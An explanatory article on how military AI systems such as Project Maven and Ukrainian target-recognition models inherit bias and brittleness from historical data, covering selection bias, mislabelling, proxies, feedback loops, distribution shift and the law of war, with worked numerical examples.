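# Bias and brittleness in military AI trained on historical data

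## What military AI learns from, and what bias and brittleness mean

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that otherwise needs human perception or judgement, such as finding a vehicle in drone video or suggesting which target to strike first. Most of it now uses machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in a large collection of past examples instead of following rules written by hand. Those examples come from earlier campaigns, test ranges, satellite archives or the public internet. Armed forces then use the system later, in a different place and often against a different enemy. The system can reproduce systematic errors in the examples, a problem called bias. It can also be brittle, meaning that it does well in tests but fails when conditions differ from those in the examples.

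The US Defense Department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The department defines AI as any machine ability to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, so the figure does not show how many of the 378 relate to the use of force.

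### The systems and their records

Project Maven is the best known of these systems. Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded it in April 2017 with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. Its first job was to automate part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS), because analysts could not keep up with millions of hours of footage. A few months later, the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* reported that the team had begun with 38 classes of object that mattered especially in that fight. The first list of objects therefore came from the needs of one campaign. People had to sort and label the data before any algorithm could learn from it.

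Maven has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes it as a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or advises people but leaves the decision to them. It takes data from satellites and other sensors, uses image recognition to help soldiers pick out possible targets, and sends strike requests up the chain of command for approval. In exercises, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's chief AI officer credited the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran.

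Target recognition, the core of Maven, learns from images in which people have labelled the objects. Ukraine now has one of the largest such collections. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reports 5 million labelled battlefield frames showing tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. Public radar data are much scarcer. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images of the ground by day or night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested SAR recognition mainly on MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles that the US defence research agency DARPA released in the 1990s. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a far larger set, but it shows only civilian vehicles.

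Decision-support systems for targeting may combine image recognition with other records, such as reports on how past enemies behaved or phone activity as a proxy for the presence of civilians. Language models, which some forces use to analyse intelligence and draft plans, learn mostly from past writing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) notes that the leading models of that time had trained on millions of web pages. Those pages record war only indirectly, through what people have written about it. Researchers have begun to test such models on military decisions with benchmarks such as *WARBENCH* (2026).

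An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It need not contain AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out that air-defence systems can meet this definition and generally run on simple hand-written rules. When an autonomous weapon does use machine learning, its recognition software may learn from the same kind of pictures as a decision-support system. Ukraine's labelled frames, for example, are used for a system that highlights targets for people watching video, for drones that steer themselves over the last stretch after an operator has picked the target, and for drones that enter an area and look for a target on their own. A recognition error in an autonomous weapon can lead straight to an attack, while in a decision-support system a person has to act on the error first.

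### How a model learns, and what its test score covers

A recognition model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often millions. It takes an image and outputs a score for each possible label, such as "tank" or "truck". During training, software feeds in an image, compares the output with the label a person gave the image, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection of images. Language models learn in much the same way, except that the "label" is the next word of the text, so nobody has to supply it.

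A model could score perfectly on its training images by memorising them, so developers set part of the collection aside before training and measure accuracy only on this held-out part. The score shows how well the model handles new images from the same collection, but it shows little about images from elsewhere, because the held-out images share nearly everything with the training images, including the camera, the season, the terrain and the people who did the labelling.

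Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, points out that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates, so a random split of the collection puts almost the same image in both the training and test sets. In Shaya's experiment, a network reached 96.8% accuracy on held-out images from the scenes in its training data but 22.8% on images from new scenes. Medicine has had the same problem. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites 2018 work on pneumonia-detection models whose performance varied between hospitals and which could exploit hospital-specific information. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the conditions of a test as part of the claim that the test supports. On that view, an accuracy figure is incomplete unless it comes with where and when it was measured.

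This matters more now that countries have begun to share battlefield data. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's platform of labelled frames. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the first product of the deal would protect a British defence site from protesters and spies. Britain is also considering using the data for "decision support and target identification functions", according to a defence source quoted in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026). A model's score on held-out Ukrainian frames would measure its performance only on the Ukrainian front, so anyone who wanted to know how well it performs at a British base or in a later war would have to test it there.

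### Two meanings of bias

Neither experts nor states agree on what bias is. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sorts the definitions into neutral and value-laden ones. In the neutral sense, a system is biased if it is skewed towards some characteristic, environment or behaviour. For example, a self-driving car trained on London data will perform better in London than elsewhere, which is not objectionable in itself. A skew can also be deliberate. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the example of a weapon programmed to pick out one type of enemy tank.

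In its value-laden sense, bias is always a fault: it means a system's tendency to treat certain groups of people unfairly, often based on gender, age or ethnicity. SIPRI gives the example of a decision-support system that recognises light-skinned civilians at higher rates than dark-skinned ones because its training data were incomplete.

States use "bias" in the second sense when they raise it in arms-control talks. Nine states, including Germany, Canada and Mexico, have jointly warned that systems built on data reproduce existing inequalities, and Britain has said it is particularly concerned about discriminatory outcomes from skewed data sets. SIPRI accordingly defines bias in military AI as an unintended inclination towards or against certain people that is systemic and unfair. The word "systemic" excludes chance technical faults. The harm has to reflect inequalities in society, which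 can enter through the records, developers' choices or use of the system.

That definition suits the diplomatic debate, but it leaves out errors that have no obvious social content and can still kill people, such as a tendency to mistake farm trucks for military ones. Statisticians include those errors because they use "bias" to mean any systematic error in one direction, as opposed to scattered errors that tend to cancel out. Where people are concerned, bias is a systematic error that falls unfairly on certain groups. The two kinds can overlap. If one community drives most of the farm trucks, an error about those trucks is also an error about that community.

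### Brittleness and distribution shift

A brittle AI system performs well in familiar conditions, but its performance drops sharply outside them, often without warning. Definitions differ on where the drop begins. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) places it at the limits of the performance envelope the system was designed for. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) places it where inputs depart from the training data, which can happen well inside the limits the designers intended.

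Machinery usually fails in predictable and repeatable ways. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that AI failures depend more on context and are hard to anticipate. In the paper's example, a vision system trained mostly on desert terrain may struggle in jungle. A standard classifier gives no warning when this happens, because it labels every image, even unfamiliar ones. Its uncertainty estimates can also be wrong in new conditions.

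Military AI can perform worse in unfamiliar conditions without failing completely. Soldiers who used Maven told Probasco that the algorithm's performance had declined as the weather changed. It still worked, and the developers improved it. In the simulations in *Brittle by Design?* (2026), software that coordinated a mission did worse in hotter, drier and windier weather than it had been trained for, but it still outperformed simpler methods.

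Underneath both the slips and the collapses lies distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers trained and tested a model and the data it meets in use. Some notation makes this exact. Let x be an input, such as a picture, and y its correct label. Then p(x, y) is the probability of meeting that input together with that label: how often, in a given place and season, a picture like x turns up and shows a thing of kind y. Distribution shift means that

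p_train(x, y) ≠ p_deploy(x, y).

A held-out score estimates the model's average accuracy on data distributed like its training data (p_train). A commander needs to know its average accuracy on the data it will meet in deployment (p_deploy), and no number of additional test images from the training source can provide that.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that whether a shift causes failure depends on which features changed and how robust the system is to those changes. The pictures can also stay the same while their meaning changes, as when a relief agency takes over the pickup trucks that an armed group used to drive. Some shifts happen slowly within a single war. SIPRI calls these "data drift" and mentions a growing number of people with disabilities and new patterns of civilian movement as possible causes.

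### A detector in the desert and in the snow

An invented case puts the terms together. Suppose developers train a detector on drone pictures of vehicles in a desert in summer. For each vehicle the detector either raises an alarm ("military") or stays silent. An army then uses it over a town under snow, where far fewer of the vehicles are military. Three measures describe its work:

- The **detection rate** is the share of military vehicles that set off an alarm.
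- The **false alarm rate** is the share of civilian vehicles that set off an alarm.
- **Precision** is the share of alarms that point to a military vehicle.

| | Desert, held-out test | Snowy town |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles (with alarm) | 200 (190) | 20 (12) |
| Civilian vehicles (with alarm) | 800 (16) | 980 (98) |
| Detection rate | 95% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 10% |
| Precision | 92% | 11% |
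| Overall accuracy | 97% | 89% |

Overall accuracy looks tolerable in the town, though a program that never raised an alarm would reach 98% there. Precision is only about 11%, because 98 of the 110 alarms point to civilian vehicles. Snow accounts for only part of this. The base rate, the share of vehicles that are military, has also fallen from 20% to 2%. Even if the detection and false alarm rates had stayed at their desert values, precision in the town would be about 49%.

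The detector is brittle. Whether it is also biased depends on which civilian vehicles it gets wrong. If the false alarms are spread evenly over cars, vans and buses, no group bears more than its share. If most of them fall on trucks with canvas covers, and in this town those trucks belong mainly to farmers from one minority, the detector is biased too. It could also be biased without being brittle. If the people who labelled the desert pictures had marked every white pickup as military, the detector would flag white pickups at the same rate in both places. The held-out test would not expose the mistake, because the held-out labels contain it too.

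Figures for real systems seldom include all three measures. Ukraine's ministry says that its system detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, but the announcement gives no false alarm rate or precision. Even calculating that detection rate requires knowing how many targets the system missed, which is hard to establish during a war.

### Three rules of the law of war

Three rules of the law of war, or international humanitarian law, bear on these errors. They appear in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and, as customary law, bind every party to an armed conflict. Distinction requires the parties to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military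 advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other rules. In SIPRI's analysis, a system that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one can lead to a breach of distinction. One that fails to detect civilians near a real target endangers proportionality, because the estimate of expected harm may omit them.

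## How records of past operations carry bias into a model

A model can pick up errors that endanger distinction and proportionality long before anyone uses it in war. SIPRI sorts the sources of bias by the stage at which they enter. Some bias comes from society. For example, the internet may hold more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than of white ones, and a system trained on them may be more likely to flag black people as threats. Developers add more bias when they select, label and process data. Bias can also arise in use, when conditions change or when a system adapts to its operators' preferences.

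Sorting by stage helps to decide who should act, but it does not explain the four routes by which an error can travel from a soldier's report to a model's output. Selection occurs because soldiers, sensors and reporters capture only part of what happens. Labels turn somebody's judgement about each case into the answer that the model has to reproduce. Proxies are things developers can measure, used in place of things they cannot. Feedback loops can form when a model's output determines where people look next.

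### Selection

Patrols log attacks on the roads they drive, drones film the places they are sent to, and reporters cover what they can reach. *Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict* (Price and Ball, 2014) uses the term "coverage rate" for the share of real events in a category that ends up in the data. If N attacks happen in a district with coverage rate c, the record holds about cN of them. A model trained only on that record cannot distinguish a district with few attacks from one with poor coverage.

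Suppose two districts, East and West, each have 100 attacks. Troops have more posts in East, so they observe 60% of the attacks there and 40% of those in West. The record shows 60 attacks in East and 40 in West, and a model trained on it will rate East as 1.5 times as dangerous. More years of data collected in the same way would increase the model's confidence in this wrong estimate.

Price and Ball, statisticians at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, describe four lists of people killed in the Syrian governorate of Tartus, each kept by a different organisation. All four peak in May 2013, the month of an alleged massacre in Banias. Three show very few deaths before or after that month, but the Violations Documentation Centre's list shows killings rising month after month for a year beforehand. A forecasting model trained on any of the other three would have learned that Tartus was safe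 apart from one disaster. The Centre's list may also be incomplete, and nobody can tell from the list alone how many deaths are missing.

Military logs have the same weakness. The war in Iraq offers an unusual chance to measure it, because two independent tallies cover the same years. One is the US military's reports of "significant activities", or SIGACTs, which WikiLeaks released in October 2010. *Iraq War Logs* (2010), by the project Iraq Body Count, found that 54,910 of these reports recorded a total of 109,032 deaths between 2004 and 2009. The other tally is Iraq Body Count's own database of civilian deaths, which draws mainly on media reports and adds information from morgues, hospitals and aid groups.

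Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts (2013), in *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count*, took a sample of entries from the military's logs and looked for each one in Iraq Body Count's database. They estimated that the database already contained 46.3% of the deaths in the logs. They found likely matches for 94.1% of the events that killed 20 people or more, but for only 17.4% of those that killed one person. Iraq Body Count's own comparison gave a much higher overall figure, 81% of civilian deaths.

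The two comparisons agree on large events, but for single killings their match rates are 17% and 74%. *Revisiting the analysis of event size bias in the Iraq Body Count*, by Ball and Price, attributes the gap chiefly to "composite" records. *The violent death toll from the Iraq War* explains that many entries in the database combine several events. An entry may cover all the victims of violence who passed through the Baghdad morgue in a month, minus those with entries of their own. One entry that Ball and Price discuss covers 35 bodies found across Baghdad on 1 November 2006. The military logs also contain 35 bodies for that day, in 27 entries. Iraq Body Count treated them as the same 35 people, but the composite entry has too little detail to show whether all of them were the same or only some.

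Ball and Price conclude that Carpenter and colleagues probably missed some matches and that Iraq Body Count probably accepted too many. Members of Iraq Body Count's team disagree. The true match rate for small events is therefore unknown, though everyone involved accepts that they go unrecorded more often than large ones. Ball and Price also corrected their 2014 article, which had assumed that the public database listed every source for each event. Complete source counts for four sample months showed a stronger link between the number of victims and the number of sources. Events with 15 or more victims had 12.5 sources on average, while killings of one person had 2.8, few enough that similar killings could easily have had none.

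A model trained on such a record will overrate car bombs and underrate assassinations, drive-by shootings and checkpoint killings. These small incidents caused most of the deaths newly revealed by the logs. If one armed group favours bombs, the model will also overrate that group's share of the violence.

The two tallies also differ on the timing of events. For Baghdad between mid-2004 and early 2009, their total deaths are fairly close, at roughly 30,000 in the media-based tally and 34,000 in the military one. But the typical difference between their daily event counts is about as large as the number of events on a typical day. Agreement on small events is worst at the height of the violence in 2006 and 2007, when only about a quarter of the military tally's single-death entries have a counterpart in the media-based tally within a day. Software that learned from one tally how soon attacks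 follow each other would have learned a different pattern from the other tally.

Records can also contain events that never happened. Miller, Kishi and colleagues (2022), who have run large conflict databases, warn in *An agenda for addressing bias in conflict data* that automated collection can record a film that "bombed" at the box office as an attack, or enter an old attack again when newspapers mark its anniversary. A rise in recorded cases may also reflect greater attention. Records of sexual violence in war, for instance, may have multiplied partly because governments and researchers began to ask for them.

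### Labels

A model that classifies people learns from what someone wrote down about them. In the Iraq logs, soldiers sorted the dead into "Civilian", "Host Nation", "Friendly" and "Enemy", and labelled 23,984 of them "Enemy". Iraq Body Count compared a sample of these entries with press reports and other public sources, and estimated that those sources contradicted the "Enemy" label for about 3,485 people, or one in seven. It also found a major omission in the entries on the two US assaults on Fallujah in 2004. Corroborated sources report at least 1,226 civilian deaths there, while the logs contain almost 800 "Enemy" deaths and at most a few civilian ones.

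The comparison does not prove that the logs contain 3,485 mistakes, because press reports can also be wrong, and Iraq Body Count's own sources already conflicted in some of the disputed cases. But a model trained on the logs would be trained to treat the military's label as correct in every disputed case, whether or not it was.

A little arithmetic shows the effect. Let p be the true share of fighters among people who fit some description, such as young men standing together near a road. Suppose the people who labelled past cases always recognised fighters but also wrote "enemy" for a share e of the civilians. The model will then learn to give this description a score of

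p + (1 − p)e.

If one in ten such men is a fighter and the labellers misjudged three civilians in ten, the score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, almost four times the true share. The model has learned to predict the labellers' judgements. As with the white pickups in the desert example, a held-out test would not expose the mistake. Scores would be inflated for people of every description if labellers misjudged all civilians equally often, but mainly for young men if they misjudged mainly young men.

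SIPRI describes a hypothetical system that is trained on records labelling armed groups of young men as enemies and then flags men who are hunting or firing in celebration. In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, Acheson (2025) points to "signature strikes" as a practice that could produce such labels. In these strikes, US drones attacked people because of patterns in their observed behaviour, without substantial intelligence about who they were. If an army records the people it killed this way as militants and later trains a model on those records, the model will learn the old targeting rule as its definition of a militant. Acheson, who directs the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will and wants states to keep AI out of military systems altogether, offers signature strikes as a warning and names no army that has trained a model on their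 results. The same concern applies to the training labels of Lavender, the Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants.

### Proxies

No sensor can detect civilian status. Sensors pick up uniforms, vehicles, movements and phone signals, and developers have to decide which of these to use as proxies for it. A uniform is a good proxy for a soldier. When fighters wear ordinary clothes, developers have to rely on assumptions about how the enemy behaves. Bruun and Bo, researchers at SIPRI, give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy in a place where migrant workers use them too.

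SIPRI explored such cases with 15 experts at a workshop in February 2025. In one scenario, loitering munitions, which are drones that wait in the air for a target and then dive into it, identified weapons stores and temporary command centres by their shape, layout and building materials. The experts worried more about the command centres. A building is a command centre only because of what people do in it, and software trained without data on local religious customs may misclassify a gathering for worship as military activity. In another scenario, the munition held its fire when it detected arms raised above the head, a proxy for surrender. People surrender in other ways in some cultures, and there is little footage of surrenders to train a model on. These scenarios are hypothetical, so they show how errors could arise but not how often they do.

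Proxies can also cause a model to undercount people. Suppose developers calibrate a phone-based count of civilians in a wealthy quarter where 1,000 residents carry 800 active phones. The software will then count 1.25 people per phone. In a poor quarter with 1,000 residents and 200 phones, it will report 250 people. The estimate of civilians at risk is then a quarter of the true number, even though the labels are correct and the phone count is accurate.

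A model may learn correlations that its designers never intended, as SIPRI warns, and these can act as proxies. Deleting ethnicity from the data does little good if the model can infer it from district, dialect or type of phone.

### Feedback loops

In the earlier example of East and West, attacks are equally common in both districts, but the record stands at 60 to 40. The army now uses that record to decide where to patrol, and logs attacks only where it patrols. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed this situation for police patrols in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, using an urn model. The urn starts with 60 red balls for East and 40 black balls for West. Each day, a ball drawn at random determines which district the patrol visits, then goes back in the urn. If the patrol meets an attack, which happens with probability λ in either district, another ball of the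 same colour goes in.

On the first day the expected number of new entries is 0.6λ for East and 0.4λ for West. The next logged attack therefore comes from East with probability 0.6. Once it is in the record, East's expected share is

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 60.6/101 = 0.6.

The same calculation shows that any later share has an expected value after the next entry equal to its value before. On average, the new data therefore never correct the record, even though the two districts are equally dangerous. In any single run, the share drifts a little and then settles at a random value. Ensign and colleagues take the distribution of this final value from a known theorem about urns, and it depends only on the numbers of balls at the start. With a start of 60 and 40, the final value has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. With 600 and 400, the standard deviation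 is only about 1.5 points, so a larger biased record makes the share less likely to move far from its biased starting value.

If the army instead sends every patrol to the district with the most recorded attacks, West gets no patrols and adds no entries to the record. After k more logged attacks, East's share of the record is (60 + k)/(100 + k), which approaches 100% as k grows.

Sending patrols in proportion to recorded crime can also end with every patrol in one district, even if the true crime rates differ only slightly. Ensign and colleagues model two districts where a visit has an 11% and a 10% chance of meeting a crime. A fair split would give the busier district 52% of the patrols. But with 52% of the patrols and more crime per patrol, that district produces 55% of the new entries, which brings it still more patrols. In their urn model, it eventually receives all of them. The same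 thing happened when the team simulated two districts with data from Oakland, California, where the busier district should have received 57% of the police but ended up with 100%.

Information that arrives whether or not a patrol is present, such as reports from residents, weakens the loop. In the equal-rate example, these reports would come from both East and West and slowly pull the record towards 50%. Where the true rates differ, Ensign and colleagues found that such reports reduce the error but do not remove it.

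A better remedy weights each logged attack by the inverse of the chance that someone was watching the place. An attack in East, patrolled with probability 0.6, counts as 1/0.6 = 1.67 attacks, and one in West counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5. The expected weight added each day is then 0.6 × λ × 1/0.6 = λ for East and 0.4 × λ × 1/0.4 = λ for West, which is correct because the districts are equally dangerous. The weights change as patrols shift. Ensign and colleagues get the same result by discarding entries at random. If East receives 60% of the patrols, they discard 60% of its entries and 40% of West's.

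The table gives East's share of the record, on average, when its true share of attacks is 50%.

| How the army uses the record | Start | After 100 more logged attacks | After 900 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols in proportion to the record | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| All patrols to the leading district | 60% | 80% | 96% |
| Patrols in proportion, attacks weighted | 60% | about 53% | about 51% |

To apply the correction, the army must know the chance that it was watching each place, which requires records of patrols that found nothing. That chance must be above zero everywhere, because weighting cannot account for attacks in a district that nobody visits. Where the chance is very small, the estimate becomes erratic, because a single recorded attack in a place watched 1% of the time counts as 100.

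The remedy also assumes that patrols find attacks at the true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and concede that the remedy may fail without it. The assumption is doubtful in war, because a patrol can draw fire or scare attackers away.

The urn model describes policing, and the paper contains no military data, but the same loop could form around any model that steers sensors. For example, a model might send drones where it expects enemy vehicles, analysts label the new video, and developers retrain the model on it. Armies also have satellites and intercepted signals, which may cover places their patrols avoid, much as residents' reports do in the urn model. But they lose that advantage if the model that directs the drones also decides where the satellites look. SIPRI notes a smaller loop between a system and its operator, in which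 software that learns from one user's choices comes to reproduce that user's prejudices.

### Measuring bias by group

An average error rate can hide all of this, so an audit has to calculate error rates separately for each group of people. The relevant rate depends on how the harm occurs, and SIPRI distinguishes two ways. In misidentification, a system mistakes civilians for lawful targets, and the relevant measure is the false alarm rate among civilians of each group. In a failure to identify, the system does not notice civilians, and the measure is the share of civilians in each group that it misses. SIPRI leaves aside systems that overlook enemy fighters, such as women when the training images show only male combatants, because that is a military problem and not a humanitarian one.

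Average detection rates can mislead. According to figures cited by SIPRI, people with disabilities make up about 16% of a population in peacetime and up to 30% during a conflict. Suppose a detector finds 95% of people without disabilities and 60% of people with them. Overall, it would find 89% of people in peacetime and about 85% during the conflict. A tester who saw only those averages would see a modest decline, but not that the software misses two in five people with disabilities.

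Groups that are underrepresented in the training data are usually scarce in the test data too, which makes the system's error rate for them hard to measure even when the correct labels are known. If a test set contains 20 civilians from a minority and the system misidentifies two of them, the measured error rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

An audit of real strikes needs to establish who each person was, independently of the system and of the soldiers who acted on it, but in war this is often unknown. Suppose strikes based on a system's recommendations kill 100 people, and investigators later identify 40 of them, of whom eight were civilians. The civilian share among all 100 is then between 8% and 68%. Assuming that the other 60 resemble the 40 would introduce selection bias into the audit as well, because investigators tend to reach the cases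 that had many witnesses. If the auditor instead relies on the army's own labels for the 60, every civilian recorded as an enemy counts as a success for the system.

Governments have sometimes declined to accept any overall count of deaths, let alone one broken down by group. *Counting the dead and making the dead count* describes how the British government responded in 2006 to a survey in *The Lancet* that estimated about 655,000 excess deaths in Iraq. Lord Triesman, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Lords that there were "no comprehensive or reliable figures" for deaths since 2003. Measuring the failure to identify civilians is even harder, because it requires a count of everyone present, including people the software did not detect.

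### Repairing the data

The usual recommendation is to use more representative data. Bruun and Bo argue that the more closely a dataset matches the place where a model will be used, the lower the risk of misidentification and missed civilians, and that this requires diverse teams to collect and label the data. They also warn that because data about a population have to come from that population, an army that wants a fairer model may have to expand its surveillance of the civilians it means to protect.

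Representative data mainly help with selection. Developers can also give extra weight to examples from a group that is scarce in the data, as in the patrol correction, but weighting cannot help if the data contain, for example, nobody in a wheelchair. Neither step fixes wrong labels, because a model trained on more wrongly labelled young men learns the same error. Someone has to judge a sample of cases again using other sources, as Iraq Body Count did with the "Enemy" dead. To test a proxy, developers need a direct count in each community where they plan to use it. To counter feedback loops, an army can send some patrols or drones to places chosen at random, whatever the model recommends. Every place then has some chance of being watched, though some flights will go where the model predicts little of interest.

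### The Pentagon's bias exercises

From 29 January to 27 February 2024, the US Defense Department ran a public contest, with $24,000 in prizes, to find biased behaviour in language models, beginning with open-source chatbots. Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reported that the rules defined bias as a disproportionate impact on a group protected by US federal law. That definition suits an American employer or hospital better than a foreign war, where a model's errors may depend on a person's clan or dialect.

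In autumn 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had more than 200 clinicians and health analysts test three popular language models, using fictional patients, as summarisers of clinical notes and as medical advisers. According to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025), they produced over 800 findings of potential biases and vulnerabilities. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that some of the biases related to demographics, but would not share much more and did not name the models (*Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’*, 2025). Outsiders do not know how many findings concerned bias or how many exchanges the participants had, so they cannot calculate an error rate for any group. The office planned to build benchmark datasets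 from the results for judging future products, and a playbook so that other parts of the department could run such tests.

Until August 2025 the office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, who then placed it under the department's research and engineering chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The department's AI strategy of January 2026, as Defense One (2026) reported, rejects diversity programmes and bars models whose "ideological 'tuning'" interferes with truthful answers. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required testing and evaluation of AI across the national security agencies and forbade them to use AI to "embed ideological bias". Both documents treat bias as a political slant in what a model tells its users. A ban on ideological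 bias therefore does not cover a detector that overlooks people in wheelchairs, though the testing that the memorandum requires could reveal this failure if testers report errors by group.

### Intended skew and bias that remains

Some bias in a military system is deliberate. The law of war requires armies to treat fighters and civilians differently, and a developer may tilt a model towards "civilian" in doubtful cases, accepting more missed targets for fewer wrongful attacks. SIPRI's neutral sense of bias covers such choices, and calling them faults would make the word useless for engineering. Acheson replies, in effect, that intent can make bias worse, since someone could program a weapon to single out people by markers of identity.

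A model's bias can reflect a real statistical pattern and still be a poor basis for attack. Suppose a town of 10,000 people contains 200 fighters, 190 of whom are among its 2,500 men of fighting age. A model that flagged every man of that age would catch 95% of the fighters, but 2,310 of the men it flagged, or 92%, would not be fighters.

Developers also cannot remove every unfair difference, partly because of arithmetic. The invented desert detector's precision fell from 92% to 49% when the share of military vehicles fell from 20% to 2%, although its detection and false alarm rates did not change. If one community has the higher share and another the lower, about half the alarms in the second community are wrong, even though the detector's error rates are the same in both. Developers could make the detector stricter there until precision matched, but it would then miss more of the real military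 vehicles. As long as the base rates differ and the detector is imperfect, the two communities cannot have the same detection rate, false alarm rate and precision, so someone has to choose which difference to accept.

Miller and colleagues hold that all datasets have biases, and that some result from reasonable choices, such as keeping definitions fixed so that years remain comparable or changing them to include new kinds of violence. Bruun and Bo call removing all bias from military AI "a nearly impossible task" and argue for limiting the consequences of bias. They want several layers of human verification for decision-support systems. Users of autonomous weapons may have no chance to check an output before the attack, so Bruun and Bo would restrict these weapons to situations that do not depend on judging human behaviour, such as an attack on clearly identifiable military objects in an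 area without civilians.

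## Why accuracy falls when conditions change

Training data with even coverage and correct labels still describes only the time and place it came from. The data a model receives in use can differ from it in several ways, and a remedy for one kind of distribution shift may not help with another.

### Three kinds of shift

There are two ways to split the probability of meeting a picture x together with its correct label y:

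p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x) = p(y) × p(x|y).

The first multiplies the frequency of pictures like x, p(x), by the share of them that show a thing of kind y, p(y|x). The second multiplies the frequency of things of kind y, p(y), by the share of them that look like x, p(x|y).

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. Suppose an army trains a detector mostly on pictures from low-flying drones, then flies the drones higher, so that vehicles appear from above. A tank seen from above should still be labelled a tank, but the model has learned from few pictures taken at that angle. Say it errs on 2% of side views and 30% of overhead views. If 95% of the training and test pictures are side views, its average error is 0.95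 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. If 80% of the new pictures are overhead views, the average rises to 24.4%. Much smaller changes can also shift the inputs. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter written for the US Air Force, mentions dirt on a sensor, slow changes in the landscape and updates to a sensor's software.

Label shift is a change in the base rate of each kind of thing, p(y), while each kind looks the same as before. It happens when an army moves a detector from a front full of military vehicles to one with very few. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, argue that the label shift assumption suits cases where the thing being predicted causes the observation, as a disease causes symptoms or an object causes an image.

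Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x. For example, an army might start using a type of truck that only civilians drove before. Pictures of the truck look the same, but many now need a different label.

| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Military case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | How often each kind of picture turns up | What each picture means | Drones film from a new angle |
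| Label | The base rate | How each kind of vehicle looks | A front with few military vehicles |
| Concept | What a picture means | Possibly the pictures themselves | An army adopts a civilian truck |

The types of shift overlap. Lipton and colleagues point out that a cough is weak evidence of pneumonia in normal times and stronger evidence in an epidemic, so a change in base rate also changes the meaning of an ambiguous input. The types still differ in how the military vehicles look. They look the same as before on the quiet front, but some look like civilian vehicles after the army adopts the truck. Tamang and colleagues also count the arrival of new classes as a shift in meaning, as when a classifier trained only on dogs and cats is given a fox and labels it as one or the other.

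### One detector, two roads

The invented desert detector, which raises an alarm for 95% of military vehicles and 2% of civilian ones, would lose precision in a town with few military vehicles even if those two rates held. That is label shift. If π is the base rate of military vehicles, the share of alarms that are correct is

precision = 0.95π / (0.95π + 0.02(1 − π)).

The table applies this to two roads with 20,000 vehicles each.

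| | Half are military | One in 200 is military |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles (with alarm) | 10,000 (9,500) | 100 (95) |
| Civilian vehicles (with alarm) | 10,000 (200) | 19,900 (398) |
| Precision | 98% | 19% |
| Overall accuracy | 96.5% | 98.0% |

Nearly every alarm is right on the first road, but four out of five are wrong on the second. Overall accuracy is still slightly higher on the second road, because the detector correctly raises no alarm for most of the civilian vehicles. To reach 98% precision there, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.01%, some 200 times lower than its current rate. The first road resembles many test sets. Lipton and colleagues observe that developers commonly train vision systems on balanced classes, although classes are rarely balanced in the real world.

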